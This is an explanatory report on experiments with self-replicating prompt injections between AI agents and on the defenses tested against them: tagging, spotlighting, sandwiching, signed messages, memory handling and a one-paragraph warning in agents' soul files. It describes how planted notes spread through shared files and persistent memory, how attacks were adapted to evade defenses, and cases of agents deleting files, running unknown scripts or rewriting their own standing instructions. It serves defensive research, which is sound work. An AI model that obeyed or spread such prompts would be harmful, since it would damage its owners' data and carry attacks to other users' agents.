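# Defenses that stopped or slowed the spread of self-replicating prompts between AI agents in experiments

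## How a prompt spreads between agents and where it can be interrupted

A self-replicating prompt is text that makes an AI agent carry out an instruction and pass the same text on to other agents. Research on such prompts began with the Morris II email worm, which *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) described along with a first defense against it. In ordinary computing, a worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, usually by exploiting a software flaw. A self-replicating prompt spreads when an agent follows the instructions in the text it reads.

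An agent is a language model that can read messages, use tools and act over several steps. The model itself only takes in and produces text, but the software around it turns some of its output into actions. When the model writes a request to open a file or send an email, the software does so and returns the result to the model as more text. This repeats until the task is complete. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant that people install on their own computers. It had more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. OpenClaw's model has tools for running commands, handling files and posting to chat services. It also has a set of plain text files that hold the agent's character, working rules and memory, and OpenClaw loads the main ones into the model's input at the start of every session. Text that gets into these persistent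 files can keep shaping the agent's behavior long after the conversation that put it there.

### Why a model obeys text that it should only read

A language model might carry out instructions in a letter it is given to read, because the owner's request, the standing rules and the letter all reach it as one stream of text. The model is trained to follow instructions, and an instruction inside a letter looks much like any other. Zhang and colleagues point out that in OpenClaw, every word in the input influences what the model writes next, regardless of where the word came from.

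Prompt injection exploits this with text, in material an agent reads, that the agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) links the growing concern to assistants' new ability to access a user's data in other apps and act for that user. Unlike a chatbot, an injected agent can send its bad answer to others.

Developers have tried to restore the missing boundary between instructions and data. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) mentions two approaches: structured queries, which put instructions and data in separate channels, and training that teaches a model to rank its owner's instructions above anything it finds in a document. Training has helped. One trick that fooled OpenAI's GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time works less than 10% of the time on the later GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt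 injection test* (2026). But OpenAI said in December 2025 that some attacks of this kind on its AI browser would probably persist, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*. A defense that fails on a small share of attempts may be tolerable when an attacker has to make each attempt by hand, but it is less reassuring when every success produces a new agent that makes its own attempts.

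### The cycle in four steps

Suppose someone adds a note to the bottom of an office tea rota, asking whoever reads it to wish everyone a good morning and copy the note into the next document they write. A person would ignore it. But suppose two colleagues, Ana and Ben, each have an assistant that reads and writes files for them.

The cycle starts when an agent reads the prompt. Ana asks her assistant whose turn it is to buy the milk, and the software gives the model the whole rota, including the note. The assistant may obey the note immediately, or it may save the request to a persistent file as if it were a standing preference of Ana's. A week later, Ana asks the assistant to type up the minutes of a meeting, and it acts on the request by opening them with a cheerful good morning. It also ends the minutes with a copy of the note, which reaches Ben's assistant when it reads them. Each transmission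 from an infected agent to another agent is a hop. An infected agent is one that has taken up the prompt, though studies differ in how they decide that it has.

The good morning stands in for whatever an attacker wants, such as private data. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues attack techniques, notes in *LLM Prompt Self-Replication* that attackers typically pair the copying instruction with other malicious ones. Zhang and colleagues found that some agents failed to carry out the harmful command but still passed the prompt to their neighbours. They called these agents asymptomatic carriers. A defense that only suppresses the good morning therefore lets the note keep spreading.

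*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated an arrangement close to Ana and Ben's, in which each user had an assistant with a private memory and shared files were the only connection between assistants. Once a clean assistant read a file that carried the prompt, it usually took up the prompt's goal: 69% of the time with GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant of four models, and practically always with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But only between 18% and 55% of reads were of such a file. The chain mostly broke at the writing stage, where infected assistants left the goal out of about three in ten files and often reworded or lost the copying instruction. The attack relied on an outside server to restore the text in each new file, so an assistant that could contact only approved servers would have been a harder target. Still, the results suggest that the last step, writing, deserves as much attention as the first,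 which is where most intuitive defenses are applied.

Self-replicating prompts can also arise without anyone setting out to write one. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack its other models, had come up with self-replicating injections in simulated environments. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that agents copied the injections into their own emails and files, and that OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation.

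### Five places to cut the chain

Two families of defense work while the agent reads a message. One is tagging, which labels the message with its origin, such as the name of the agent that wrote it, so that the next agent can tell another agent's text from its owner's. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was the first paper to test tagging against self-replicating prompts.

Spotlighting changes or marks off untrusted text so that a model can tell it apart from instructions. A version in *Zombie Agents* (2026) puts a pair of symbols around a web page and tells the model never to obey anything between them.

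A guard model is a separate model or classifier that inspects messages and blocks suspect ones. It can screen incoming messages or check what an agent has read before the agent stores it. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, an off-the-shelf classifier checked each memory before the assistant saved it.

Capability separation interrupts the spread at the point where an agent would act on text it has read. The agent can still process untrusted text, but that text cannot determine which actions the agent takes. An assistant built this way could summarize the tea rota, including the note, but its next actions would depend only on Ana's request.

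A self-copy filter blocks model output that repeats suspicious parts of the input. Cohen and colleagues based theirs on the fact that a self-replicating prompt has to appear in both the model's input and its output.

These families differ in what they rely on to stop the prompt. Tagging and spotlighting give the model better information but leave the decision to the same model the prompt is meant to influence. Capability separation and self-copy filters can run as ordinary software outside that model. A guard model falls somewhere in between, since it doesn't carry out the agent's task but can still misjudge what it reads.

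### The reproduction number

Whether a prompt dies out or takes over depends on a quantity from the study of disease. The reproduction number is the average number of new agents that each infected agent infects. *Epidemics on Networks* (2024) gives the usual reading of it: above one, each infection causes more than one further infection and the spread can become exponential; below one, each causes less than one. In the simplest case,

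reproduction number = contacts per infected agent × chance of infection per contact.

If an infected agent writes to 5 others and each has a 0.6 chance of being infected, it infects an average of 5 × 0.6 = 3 agents, which is the reproduction number. The first three hops add 3, 9 and 27 agents, and the fifth adds 243. A defense that halves the chance to 0.3 lowers the reproduction number to 1.5. The fifth hop then adds fewer than 8 agents, so the defense looks successful in a short experiment. But because the reproduction number is still above one, the outbreak keeps growing until clean agents become scarce, and the tenth hop adds about 58. With 5 contacts per agent, the chance has to drop below 0.2 to bring the reproduction number below one.

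A defense slows a prompt's spread if it lowers the reproduction number but leaves it above one, and stops the spread across a population if it brings the number below one. Even below one, some agents will still be infected. One infected agent leads to an average outbreak of ten agents, including itself, at a reproduction number of 0.9, and two at 0.5.

Spread depends on the chance that a contact passes on the prompt, multiplied by the number of contacts per agent. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of AI agents that trade in simulated markets, concludes that making the model more resistant therefore works as well as reducing its contacts by the same factor. If the chance cannot be brought below 0.6, cutting contacts from 5 to 1 gives the same safety as keeping all five and lowering the chance to 0.12. More contacts require a lower chance. On a forum where every agent reads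 every post, each of 50 agents has 49 contacts, so the chance has to fall to about 2% before growth ends. A defense that lets through one attempt in ten would contain the prompt in the five-contact office, but on the forum each infected agent would still infect almost five others.

The reproduction number also depends on how long an agent carries the prompt, though the short formula doesn't show this. Epidemiologists often write the number as contacts per unit of time, times the chance of infection per contact, times how long an individual stays infectious, as *The contact network of patients in a regional healthcare system* does. "Contacts" in the short formula must therefore include every contact made while an agent carries the prompt. Persistent files and shared documents lengthen that period. In one run of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps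 and accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. Cleaning memories and withdrawing infected files can lower the reproduction number without making any model harder to fool.

Two studies estimated this number for real agents. Zhang and colleagues multiplied an assumed 5 contacts per round by the success rates they measured, and got 4.20 for the most compliant of their five models (5 × 0.84) and 2.00 for the most resistant (5 × 0.40). *Share-Borne AI Virus* counted who infected whom in simulations of 30 agents, and found that agents infected early on each infected between 1.3 and 2.1 others. The second method deserves more weight because it doesn't rely on an assumed number of contacts. Both methods gave numbers above one for undefended agents, though at 1.3 a fairly modest defense would be enough to bring the number below one.

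The average doesn't show how unevenly agents spread the infection. In those 30-agent simulations, 53% of infected agents infected nobody and the busiest 20% caused 69% of the transmissions, so a defense placed on a few widely read agents or files may work better than the same defense spread thinly. Testing only one kind of agent can also mislead when the population is mixed. Suppose each email assistant infects two coding agents but no other email assistants, and each coding agent infects one email assistant but no other coding agents. A test on either kind alone would show no spread, but in a mixed population new infections would double every two hops.

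### What a fair test has to report

In Zhang and colleagues' trials on undefended agents, the attack success rate, or the share of trials in which the attack met the study's full definition of success, ranged from 40% to 84% depending on the model. A report that a defense "holds attacks to 40%" could therefore describe a strong defense or no defense at all, unless it also gives the undefended rate for the same model. Reports also need to state what they count as infection, because studies define it differently. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocates the planted idea at the end of the experiment. *Share-Borne AI Virus* distinguishes agents that kept only the goal from those that also kept enough of the instruction to spread it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of agents kept the goal, but only 71% also kept enough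 of the instruction to spread it.

A single run in which a prompt fails to spread is weak evidence that a defense worked, because outbreaks often die out by chance. Repeated runs therefore matter more here than in most security tests. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* treats early spread as a branching process, in which each infected agent independently infects some number of its contacts. If each agent has 5 contacts and a 0.3 chance of infecting each one, about a third of outbreaks in this model die out without any defense, even though the reproduction number (the average number of agents each one infects) is 1.5.

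Experimenters should also report how many hops a test allowed. In the smaller simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, with 3 to 12 agents, the prompt infected at least one GPT-5.6 Luna assistant in 80% of runs but reached a fourth hop in only 24%. A one-hop test would have missed that decline. Short tests can also underestimate how far a prompt spreads. In 65 of 69 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the simulation ended or ran out of clean agents before the chain had clearly stopped. When the same experimenters used 30 agents, chains reached eight hops. Once most agents carry a prompt, new infections slow because few clean agents remain, which a reader could mistake for an effect of the defense.

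Test results also depend on the attacker's effort. An adapted attack is one that its author revised after learning which defense was in place, and results against unadapted attacks tend to make a defense look stronger than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. GPT-Red tries a prompt, observes the response and tries again. Help Net Security reports that it succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers succeeded in only a small share of the same set. Studies should also report the size of the search. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the search for a prompt that would spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants took 4,002 trial jobs. A similar search against Grok 4.6 was stopped after 571 because of cost. At that point about a fifth of runs were reaching a second hop, and Luna had looked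 about as resistant at a comparable stage. Grok 4.6 may be safer, or the search may have ended too early.

The last thing to measure is how much the defense disrupts normal work through failed tasks, false alarms, refusals, delay or expense. An agent that discards every message can't be infected, but it can't do its job either, so a defense's effect on spread is hard to judge without its effect on work. OpenAI reported both for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections with no change in its scores for general capability or needless refusals. Defenses more often involve a tradeoff. The memory classifier in *Share-Borne AI Virus* caught every memory that the main attack had infected, but it also rejected 4 of 24 harmless ones. The experimenters had picked those 24 because they resembled instructions, so the rate of false alarms is probably lower in daily use. Still,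 much of what people want an assistant to remember is requests of that sort, such as "always send the minutes to Ben".

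## Chains of agents: labelling messages and marking untrusted text

The simplest place to watch a prompt spread is a line of agents, where each does part of a job and passes its text to the next. In October 2024 Lee and Tiwari built such lines from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. They paired 120 user instructions with several attacks, making 360 pairs. Each attack entered through an outside document that one of the agents had to read.

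The lines ran with two levels of message sharing. Under full sharing, each agent could read everything that earlier agents had written. Under partial sharing, an agent saw only some of that history, such as the last message. With full sharing, the fourth agent can pick up the prompt from the first agent's message even if the two agents in between ignored it. If each agent sees only the previous agent's message, the prompt reaches the fourth agent only if all three earlier agents copy it. The lines remained highly vulnerable even under partial sharing.

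### Six ways to change what a model reads

Each defense in the study changed the text that reached the model, not the model itself. Suppose an agent has to find out who buys the milk, and another agent, which manages the tea rota, sends it the message "Ben buys milk". The six defenses would change the first agent's input roughly as follows.

| Defense | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Delimiting | The message with a fixed symbol at each end: << Ben buys milk >> |
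| Random-sequence enclosure | The message between two copies of a random string: q7#x Ben buys milk q7#x |
| Sandwiching | The user's task, the message, and then the user's task again |
| Instruction defense | The message, plus a warning that someone may try to change the task |
| Marking | The message with a special character between the words: Ben^buys^milk |
| Tagging | The message with its writer's name in front: [Rota agent]: Ben buys milk |

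Delimiting and random-sequence enclosure both show the model where a message begins and ends. The random string is harder for an attacker to imitate, because it doesn't exist until the software generates it. Marking puts the same signal in every part of the message, so the model doesn't have to rely on a symbol that appeared several pages earlier. Sandwiching directs the model's attention to the user's task by repeating it just before the model starts to write. The instruction defense resembles the system-prompt warnings that other researchers have tried in simulated teams.

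Tagging was Lee and Tiwari's own proposal. The software adds the label after an agent finishes writing and before the next agent reads the result, so even an infected agent's messages get labelled.

### What the label added

Tagging alone cut attack success by only 5%, but it appeared much more effective when combined with other defenses. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against tagging with sandwiching, 3% against tagging with the instruction defense, and never against tagging with marking.

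A likely explanation is that a model needs both the source of a colleague's message and a rule for text from that source to handle the message safely, and each defense supplies only one of these. A label such as "[Rota agent]" identifies the source but gives the model no reason to ignore the sentence that follows, since people routinely act on messages from colleagues. The instruction defense warns the model about attempts to change the task, but the model can't easily apply the warning if it can't distinguish the user's words from another agent's.

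The order of the results fits this account. Of the defenses combined with tagging, sandwiching helped least, and it is the only one that gives the model no rule about other agents' text. But the experiment compared combinations and did not isolate the mechanism, so this remains an interpretation.

The perfect score for marking with tagging is harder to interpret. Marking alone had already stopped every attack, so tagging had nothing left to improve. Lee and Tiwari then adapted the attack to marking, and 76% of attacks got through marking alone. They do not make clear whether the combinations faced the original attack or the adapted one. If marking with tagging faced the adapted attack, adding tagging cut the success rate from 76% to zero. If it faced only the original, the result doesn't show whether tagging helps.

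The attacks were also written by hand. Later attackers have used automated searches with thousands of trials, so even the 76% may understate what a determined attacker could have achieved in 2024.

The study also did not measure any loss of usefulness, which is a serious omission for tagging because agents in a team are supposed to act on each other's messages. When a planning agent asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the tag correctly shows that the instruction came from another agent. A model that has learned to distrust such messages might refuse both the attack and the bug fix. An experimenter could check this by running the same lines of agents without any attack and counting the finished jobs.

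Results from a line of agents are also hard to apply to larger groups. Each agent passes messages to only one other, so the reproduction number can't rise above one, with or without a defense. The results can still be used to estimate the chance of infection per contact. If an attack has to survive two hops to count as a success, a success rate of 16% means a 40% chance at each hop, because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. An agent with five contacts would then infect two others on average, and the prompt would keep spreading. At a success rate of 3%, the chance per hop would be about 17%, and the reproduction number with five contacts would be about 0.87. On these assumptions, sandwiching with tagging (16%) would only slow an outbreak, while the instruction defense with tagging (3%) would end it.

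### Labels that an attacker can't forge

A name in square brackets is ordinary text, so anyone who can write text can forge it. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) describes a stronger label, a cryptographic signature that software attaches to each message and checks on arrival. Nobody can produce a message that passes as coming from Ana's assistant without that assistant's secret key.

The test used 50 attack texts for each of 14 routes of attack. It combined signing with three other defenses: a filter for text that crosses from one agent to another, limits on what each agent may do, and a monitor for unusual behavior. The four defenses together lowered the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2%. They added 225 milliseconds to a job with six agents and 15 messages that took 4.8 seconds without them. Signing accounted for 45 of those milliseconds, or 3 per message.

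Signatures protect less against a self-replicating prompt than these figures suggest. A signature stops an outsider from posing as Ana's assistant, but if that assistant is infected, it can still write the note at the bottom of the minutes and sign the whole document with its own valid key. Ben's assistant would then receive a message that really did come from Ana's assistant. The signature would be more useful afterwards, for tracing which agent passed the note to whom.

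### Spotlighting as its inventors tested it

Marking and delimiting are older than the experiments with lines of agents. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested both at Microsoft for single models that read outside documents. In their third form of spotlighting, encoding, the software rewrites the whole document in a code such as base64, which represents any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. For example, "Ben buys milk" becomes "QmVuIGJ1eXMgbWlsaw==". The model's instructions are to decode the document without obeying anything in it.

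The test used 1,000 generated documents, each containing an injected instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents, 50% to 60% of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the instructions barely changed this. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, marking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. The protection was slightly weaker when the model answered questions about a document. Marking left 8% of attacks successful on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4, while encoding left 1.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

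Marking did not seem to hurt performance. GPT-3.5 Turbo did as well with marked text as with plain text on four standard tests, which included answering questions about a passage and judging whether a film review was favorable. GPT-4 could mostly read text encoded in base64, but GPT-3.5 Turbo made decoding mistakes and sometimes invented content, and its scores fell badly. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended marking as a minimum and encoding only for the most capable models. They advised against delimiting altogether, because an attacker who learns which symbols the software uses can imitate them.

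Hines and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it took over the reply completely, so a model that wrote a good summary and also mentioned the keyword counted as safe. This was reasonable for their purpose, and they found the same trends with a looser measure. But a self-replicating prompt can spread without taking over the reply. If an assistant types up Ana's minutes perfectly and adds the note at the end, it has passed the prompt on, but the strict measure would count this as a success for the defense.

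They also considered an attacker who has seen the model's instructions. Their answer was to generate a new marker each time the software calls the model, so that learning an old one would not help. If the software draws each of the marker's k characters from a set of N, one guess has a 1 in N^k chance of being right. With five characters from a set of 30, that is 1 in 24.3 million.

The calculation covers an attacker who tries to forge the boundary, but not one who writes something persuasive inside it. A model can recognise exactly which words came from a stranger and still do what the stranger asks. Hines and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked a clear understanding of why spotlighting helps, and they compared it to an episode in telephone history. Early networks carried callers' voices and the tones that controlled the switches on the same line. Engineers moved the control tones to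 frequencies that people rarely produce by speaking, which stopped accidents but not hobbyists who deliberately played the right tones to get free calls. Telephone companies solved the problem by sending control signals over a separate channel, but no straightforward equivalent existed for language models. If the comparison holds, spotlighting should work well against text that looks like an instruction by accident, such as a rota that asks its human readers to wash their cups, and less well against an adversary.

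### How the same techniques did later

Later tests have mostly supported this, although many used the form that its inventors advised against. AgentDojo, a popular set of simulated tasks for agents that handle email, files and bank accounts, includes a delimiting defense. *RAISED* (2026) describes how the software applies it to each new tool response. The defense is easy to install, which probably explains why so many researchers compare their own defenses with it.

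*AgentShield* (2026) found that delimiting untrusted text helped some models but not others, and in one case raised the success rate of attacks. In 160 runs with GPT-4o mini, delimiting detected no attacks by itself, while adding AgentShield's own traps for compromised agents raised detection to 71.9%. The lack of detection is a drawback in an outbreak because an agent that ignores an infected file without reporting it leaves the file in place for the next agent to read.

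*PARSE* (2026) reported better results for spotlighting. In its tests on agents that handle professional documents, agents with spotlighting completed 92.6% of their legitimate tasks, more than agents with no defense. They also blocked more attacks and completed more tasks than agents with sandwiching. However, spotlighting let more attacks through than PARSE's own method, which let through 15.6%.

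Another drawback of sandwiching is that it gives tool-using agents more to read, because the software repeats the user's task after every tool response. Repeating a 50-word task after each of 20 tool calls adds 1,000 words. The extra reading is tolerable for a short request but less so for a long brief.

*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested delimiting and sandwiching in six widely used multi-agent systems, each with one malicious agent. It ran 1,356 test cases with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Both defenses had only a limited effect, and repeating the task, as sandwiching does, sometimes made the attack more successful. One possible reason is that an agent in these systems may get its task from another agent instead of from the user. If the task has passed through an infected agent, sandwiching repeats the malicious instructions along with it.

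*ACIArena* gives a reason for caution about results from agents connected in a simple line, though it isn't a direct test of defenses against self-replication because not all of its attacks copied themselves. An and colleagues tested an existing self-spreading attack, changing the agents' roles while keeping the connections between them fixed. The attack succeeded almost every time with one set of roles and largely failed with another. Lee and Tiwari's percentages could therefore have been quite different if the same agents, in the same order, had been given other roles.

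The largest differences appear when attackers adapt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that spotlighting and sandwiching let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of attacks adapted to them. A Google DeepMind study, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), found the same pattern on Gemini 2.0. Spotlighting let through 18%, 13% and 75% of three sets of attacks that were not designed to evade it, and 82%, 65% and 82% once the attacks were adapted.

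The Gemini study is also one of the few to report the side effects of spotlighting. The quality of summaries did not change, but the untrusted text took up about twice as many tokens, the word fragments that providers use to measure and bill usage. This is roughly as expected from a version that inserts a marker after every word. Under attack, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash also returned more empty replies. Empty replies don't infect other agents, but they might be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a team.

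Newer models have changed the baseline for all these comparisons. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2 with no added defense followed only 0.2% of AgentDojo's 935 instruction attacks, or about two, so a test with this set could hardly show whether a marker helps. The 50% and 60% rates in the original spotlighting experiments describe models from 2023. But the same undefended agent fell for 49.1% of attacks that planted false data instead of instructions. A marker meant to stop a model from obeying text offers no obvious help when the text gives no order. Resistance to a familiar set of attacks also does not amount to resistance to spread. Assistants built on the later GPT-5.6 Luna still took up the planted goal from most of the infected shared files they read.

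### When the prompt is already in memory

Labels and markers act when a message arrives. Its later effect depends on the agent's memory, which Lee and Tiwari studied in a second experiment, a simulated town of 10 to 50 agents. An agent that has had dozens of conversations can't fit them all into the model's input, so its software selects the few memories it ranks as most useful at the moment. An infectious message from last week can influence today's conversation only if the software selects it.

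This ranking decided whether the prompt spread through the town. When the retrieval system did not favor the infectious text, the infection died out, even though the agents were no better at spotting an injection.

This is because the reproduction number rises with how long an agent stays infectious. Suppose an infected agent has a 0.5 chance of infecting each agent it talks to. If it keeps retrieving the prompt from memory for four conversations, it infects two others on average. If it stops retrieving the prompt after one conversation, the average is 0.5 and the outbreak shrinks.

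Forgetting is an attractive defense because it doesn't require judging which text is malicious, but an attacker can write text that the software is likely to retrieve. *Zombie Agents*, from February 2026, tested how well such text lasts. It used single web-browsing agents, so the prompt spread between sessions rather than between agents. The agents, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, first visited a malicious page during ordinary work and then carried out 20 unrelated tasks. The attack success rate was the share of those later tasks in which the agent followed the planted command.

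Some of the agents kept a running record of recent events and dropped the oldest entries when it filled up. Ordinary injections eventually dropped out of this record, but the self-renewing prompt stayed in it for the whole experiment. Other agents searched a database of 3,000 memories, where the self-renewing prompt left about 240 copies of itself, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the software retrieved 50 memories for a new task, about 23 were malicious. Forgetting ended the infection in the simulated town, but it can't be relied on to stop text designed to survive it.

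Sandwiching, instruction defense and delimiting, three of the defenses on Lee and Tiwari's list, each reduced the attack's success rate by only 10% to 15%, leaving it above 60%. *Zombie Agents* leaves testing attacks adapted to these defenses to future work, so the figures are more likely to overstate the defenses' effectiveness than to understate it.

The layout of the input may partly explain the delimiting result. The symbols enclosed only the web page, and the software added the agent's retrieved memories outside them, with no marking. A malicious instruction was therefore delimited as untrusted text when the agent first read it, but from the next session on it appeared as one of the agent's own notes. The test provides little evidence about how well delimiting would work if it also covered memories, or about marking, which *Zombie Agents* did not test.

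What the agent stored made a much larger difference. Agents that kept a word-for-word history carried out the planted command in about 77% of later tasks. The rate was about 12% for agents that wrote short reflections and between 3% and 15% for those that condensed their history into lessons. Agents often dropped the injected text as clutter when they rewrote their history. *Zombie Agents* does not call this a defense, because the instructions that survive can turn into permanent rules. The warning is fair, but a fall from 77% to 15% is still far more than any of the three prompt defenses achieved. Paraphrase may be an even greater obstacle for a prompt that has to reproduce its own wording to spread.

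*Zombie Agents* recommends that software record the origin of each memory when storing it, keep untrusted data separate from instructions whenever it writes or retrieves a memory, and check any tool call that a retrieved memory has influenced. Recording the origin extends message tagging to the memories an agent saves for its own later use. The tool-call check adds a rule to go with the label, and it runs outside the model so that persuasive text in a memory can't override it.

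## Simulated teams of agents: warnings and example memories

A simpler defense than labeling or marking each message is to tell agents in advance that self-replicating prompts exist and what to do about them. Researchers have tried this in simulated teams, using written warnings, general safety rules and invented memories of an agent refusing a malicious request. All of these rely on the model's own judgment, as tagging does. Tagging gave patchy results, but one short warning did far better. How much that warning reduces the agents' usefulness is unknown.

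### A coding team and a chain of strangers

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied what they call mind viruses, ideas or goals that agents pass on by persuading one another in ordinary messages. These include self-replicating prompts and ideas that each agent retells in its own words.

Their first experiment put six coding agents on a shared software project. The agents took jobs from a queue, worked in one sandbox (an isolated environment that protects the host computer from their actions) and could send each other private messages. The experimenters infected one agent from the start through its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else. This agent could only send messages, so it had to use them to persuade the other agents.

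Two of the planted ideas, devotion to whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were fairly benign. The other two were AI supremacy over humans and the global dominance of a single country. Another language model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote the infecting instructions over about nine rounds, and the experimenters kept the versions that spread best.

At the end of a run, the software told each of the other agents that it was about to lose its context and gave it one last turn to write in its memory file. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. The experimenters had considered judging the whole transcript, but agents sometimes went along with the idea in messages without adopting it. They had also tried questioning the agents afterwards, but this confused some models.

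The memory test is a sensible measure of belief but a weaker measure of spread. Under the scoring guide for the whale idea, an agent that only retells the infected agent's story and passes it on gets 1 point and so counts as clean, even though it is a carrier. The infection rates in the coding team may therefore understate how far the messages traveled.

The second experiment was a chain of meetings between pairs of agents. Each agent had its own sandbox with two persistent files, an empty memory file and a "soul file" describing its character and aims. As in OpenClaw, the software loaded the soul file into the system prompt each time the agent started. The file normally held OpenClaw's default text. An infected agent met a clean one, and each had ten turns to act and send messages. The software then erased the conversation, so the self-replicating prompt could survive only in files.

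In the main tests of this design, a judge model counted the second agent as infected if its files reflected the prompt's content and were likely to make it spread the prompt when it next woke up. Infected agents then met new clean agents, and the rest dropped out. The experimenters fixed the number of meetings at each hop to keep a successful prompt from making the experiment grow exponentially. The share of meetings that ended in infection estimates the chance of infection per contact.

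Most of the chain tests used prompts that asked agents to take one of four actions: create a text file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly alter how a programming tool saves files, delete the user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. The search found versions of all four prompts that spread through both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, at fairly steady rates from hop to hop.

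Ideas were less stable. Agents retold them in their own words and blended them with the default soul file, so the original message often faded while the infection rate stayed about the same. Some hops later, one prompt about American dominance had become a note about how much the agents depended on Linux. The versions that kept their content over many hops mostly relied on exact copying.

### One paragraph of warning

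The warning was a single paragraph at the end of the default soul file. It told the agent that some agents carry patterns of thought that try to spread themselves, and that the sign of one is a request to do something and also pass it on to the next agent. It told the agent to refuse such requests and help stop the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues used the first version they generated, without trying to improve it.

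In the main comparison, the warning stopped the four action prompts completely. Many warned agents also persuaded the infected agent to rewrite its own soul file. An infected agent that meets a warned one may therefore stop infecting others, which lowers the reproduction number even among agents that never received the warning. However, this repair works because an agent will rewrite its standing instructions on a stranger's advice, which is also how it was infected.

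The experimenters then adapted the attack to the warning by rerunning their search on warned Claude Haiku 4.5 agents for each of the four actions. The model that rewrote the prompts could read the full record of earlier attempts, including the refusals. After 15 rounds and more than 150 versions, no prompt had got past the first hop, and most had failed to convince even the first agent. The most successful new version of the cryptocurrency prompt infected about 5% of the agents it reached, and none of those infections led to another. In a few cases a warned agent carried out the action but refused to pass the prompt on. This ends the outbreak, but the action can still harm the agent's owner, for example by deleting files.

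The warning probably worked so well because it targets the instruction to spread, which these prompts need. In the experiments, a prompt kept spreading only if that instruction was explicit and central. Warned agents recognise an explicit instruction, but if it is vague, infected agents soon forget to pass the prompt on. Vocabulary would have been a much worse target. Many of the evolved prompts shared a distinctive style that featured resonance, protocols and science-fiction nodes, but versions of the action prompts without that style spread about as well overall.

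This is better evidence than most defenses in this field have, but the search was small compared with the thousands of trials in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, even counting the several chains run for each version. The experimenters also tested the warning with only their main search method, which was not their strongest. Using that method, they had failed to find a file-deleting prompt that would spread among unwarned Haiku agents. They then found one by letting the coding agent Claude Code repeatedly revise and test the prompt.

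The experimenters also tested the warning on only one model, only in the chain, and only against prompts that ask for an action. They didn't try it in the coding team, where an infected agent can keep arguing for 30 turns, or against prompts that spread an ideology. They say a prompt built on a jailbreak, a trick for making a model ignore its rules, might get past the warning. Written rules have been less effective in tests on working agent software.

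### Work, suspicion and storage

Several other changes to the chain lowered infection, though none of them warned the agents about self-replicating prompts. One was to give the agents a coding task and a queue of further tasks, which helped mainly by distracting them. An infected agent would start up, find its project files and continue the work without telling the next agent anything. This protection is fragile because the prompt is still in the agent's files and may resurface when the agent has less work.

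Agents with an empty soul file were easier to infect than those with the default text. But a vivid personality alone did not protect an agent. One agent with a pirate personality accepted the installation prompt and confirmed each step in pirate speech.

Presenting the meeting as part of a social network also cut infection substantially. The messages still came from a single connected agent, but the wake-up notice told the clean agent that it had signed up to a network and would periodically meet new agents. This description had some of the effect of a tag, making agents noticeably more suspicious and leading them to point out that they couldn't verify who was writing.

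Where an agent stored the prompt strongly affected how often it spread. Of the infected agents, 88% had stored it in the soul file, and 55% of their later meetings led to a new infection. The rate was 17% for the other 12%, which had stored it in some other file. For infections to keep growing, each infected agent needs about two contacts at the 55% rate and about six at the 17% rate.

The gap came mainly from meetings in which the first agent didn't pass the prompt on properly. This happened in 68% of meetings when the prompt was in another file, often because the agent didn't mention it, and in 23% when it was in the soul file. When the first agent did pass it on properly, the second accepted it 55% of the time in one case and 71% in the other. This makes sense because the software gives the model the soul file at every start, while the model has to open any other file and treat its contents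 as still relevant.

The obvious defense is to stop agents from editing any file that the software loads into the system prompt. But this may achieve less than the 17% suggests. The agents chose where to store the prompt, and those that kept it out of the soul file may have been less convinced by it to begin with. An attacker who knew that the soul file was locked would also write prompts suited to the other files, and some of the ideological prompts already spread just as well through them.

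### Resistant models and resistant ideas

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model in the chain. Even when the experimenters wrote the prompt directly into its soul file, the model refused to follow the prompt, removed it and warned the other agent. A separate search found no prompts that would spread through Sonnet agents with an empty soul file, even when the requested action was harmless. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as if it always had the warning in its system prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its soul file was empty.

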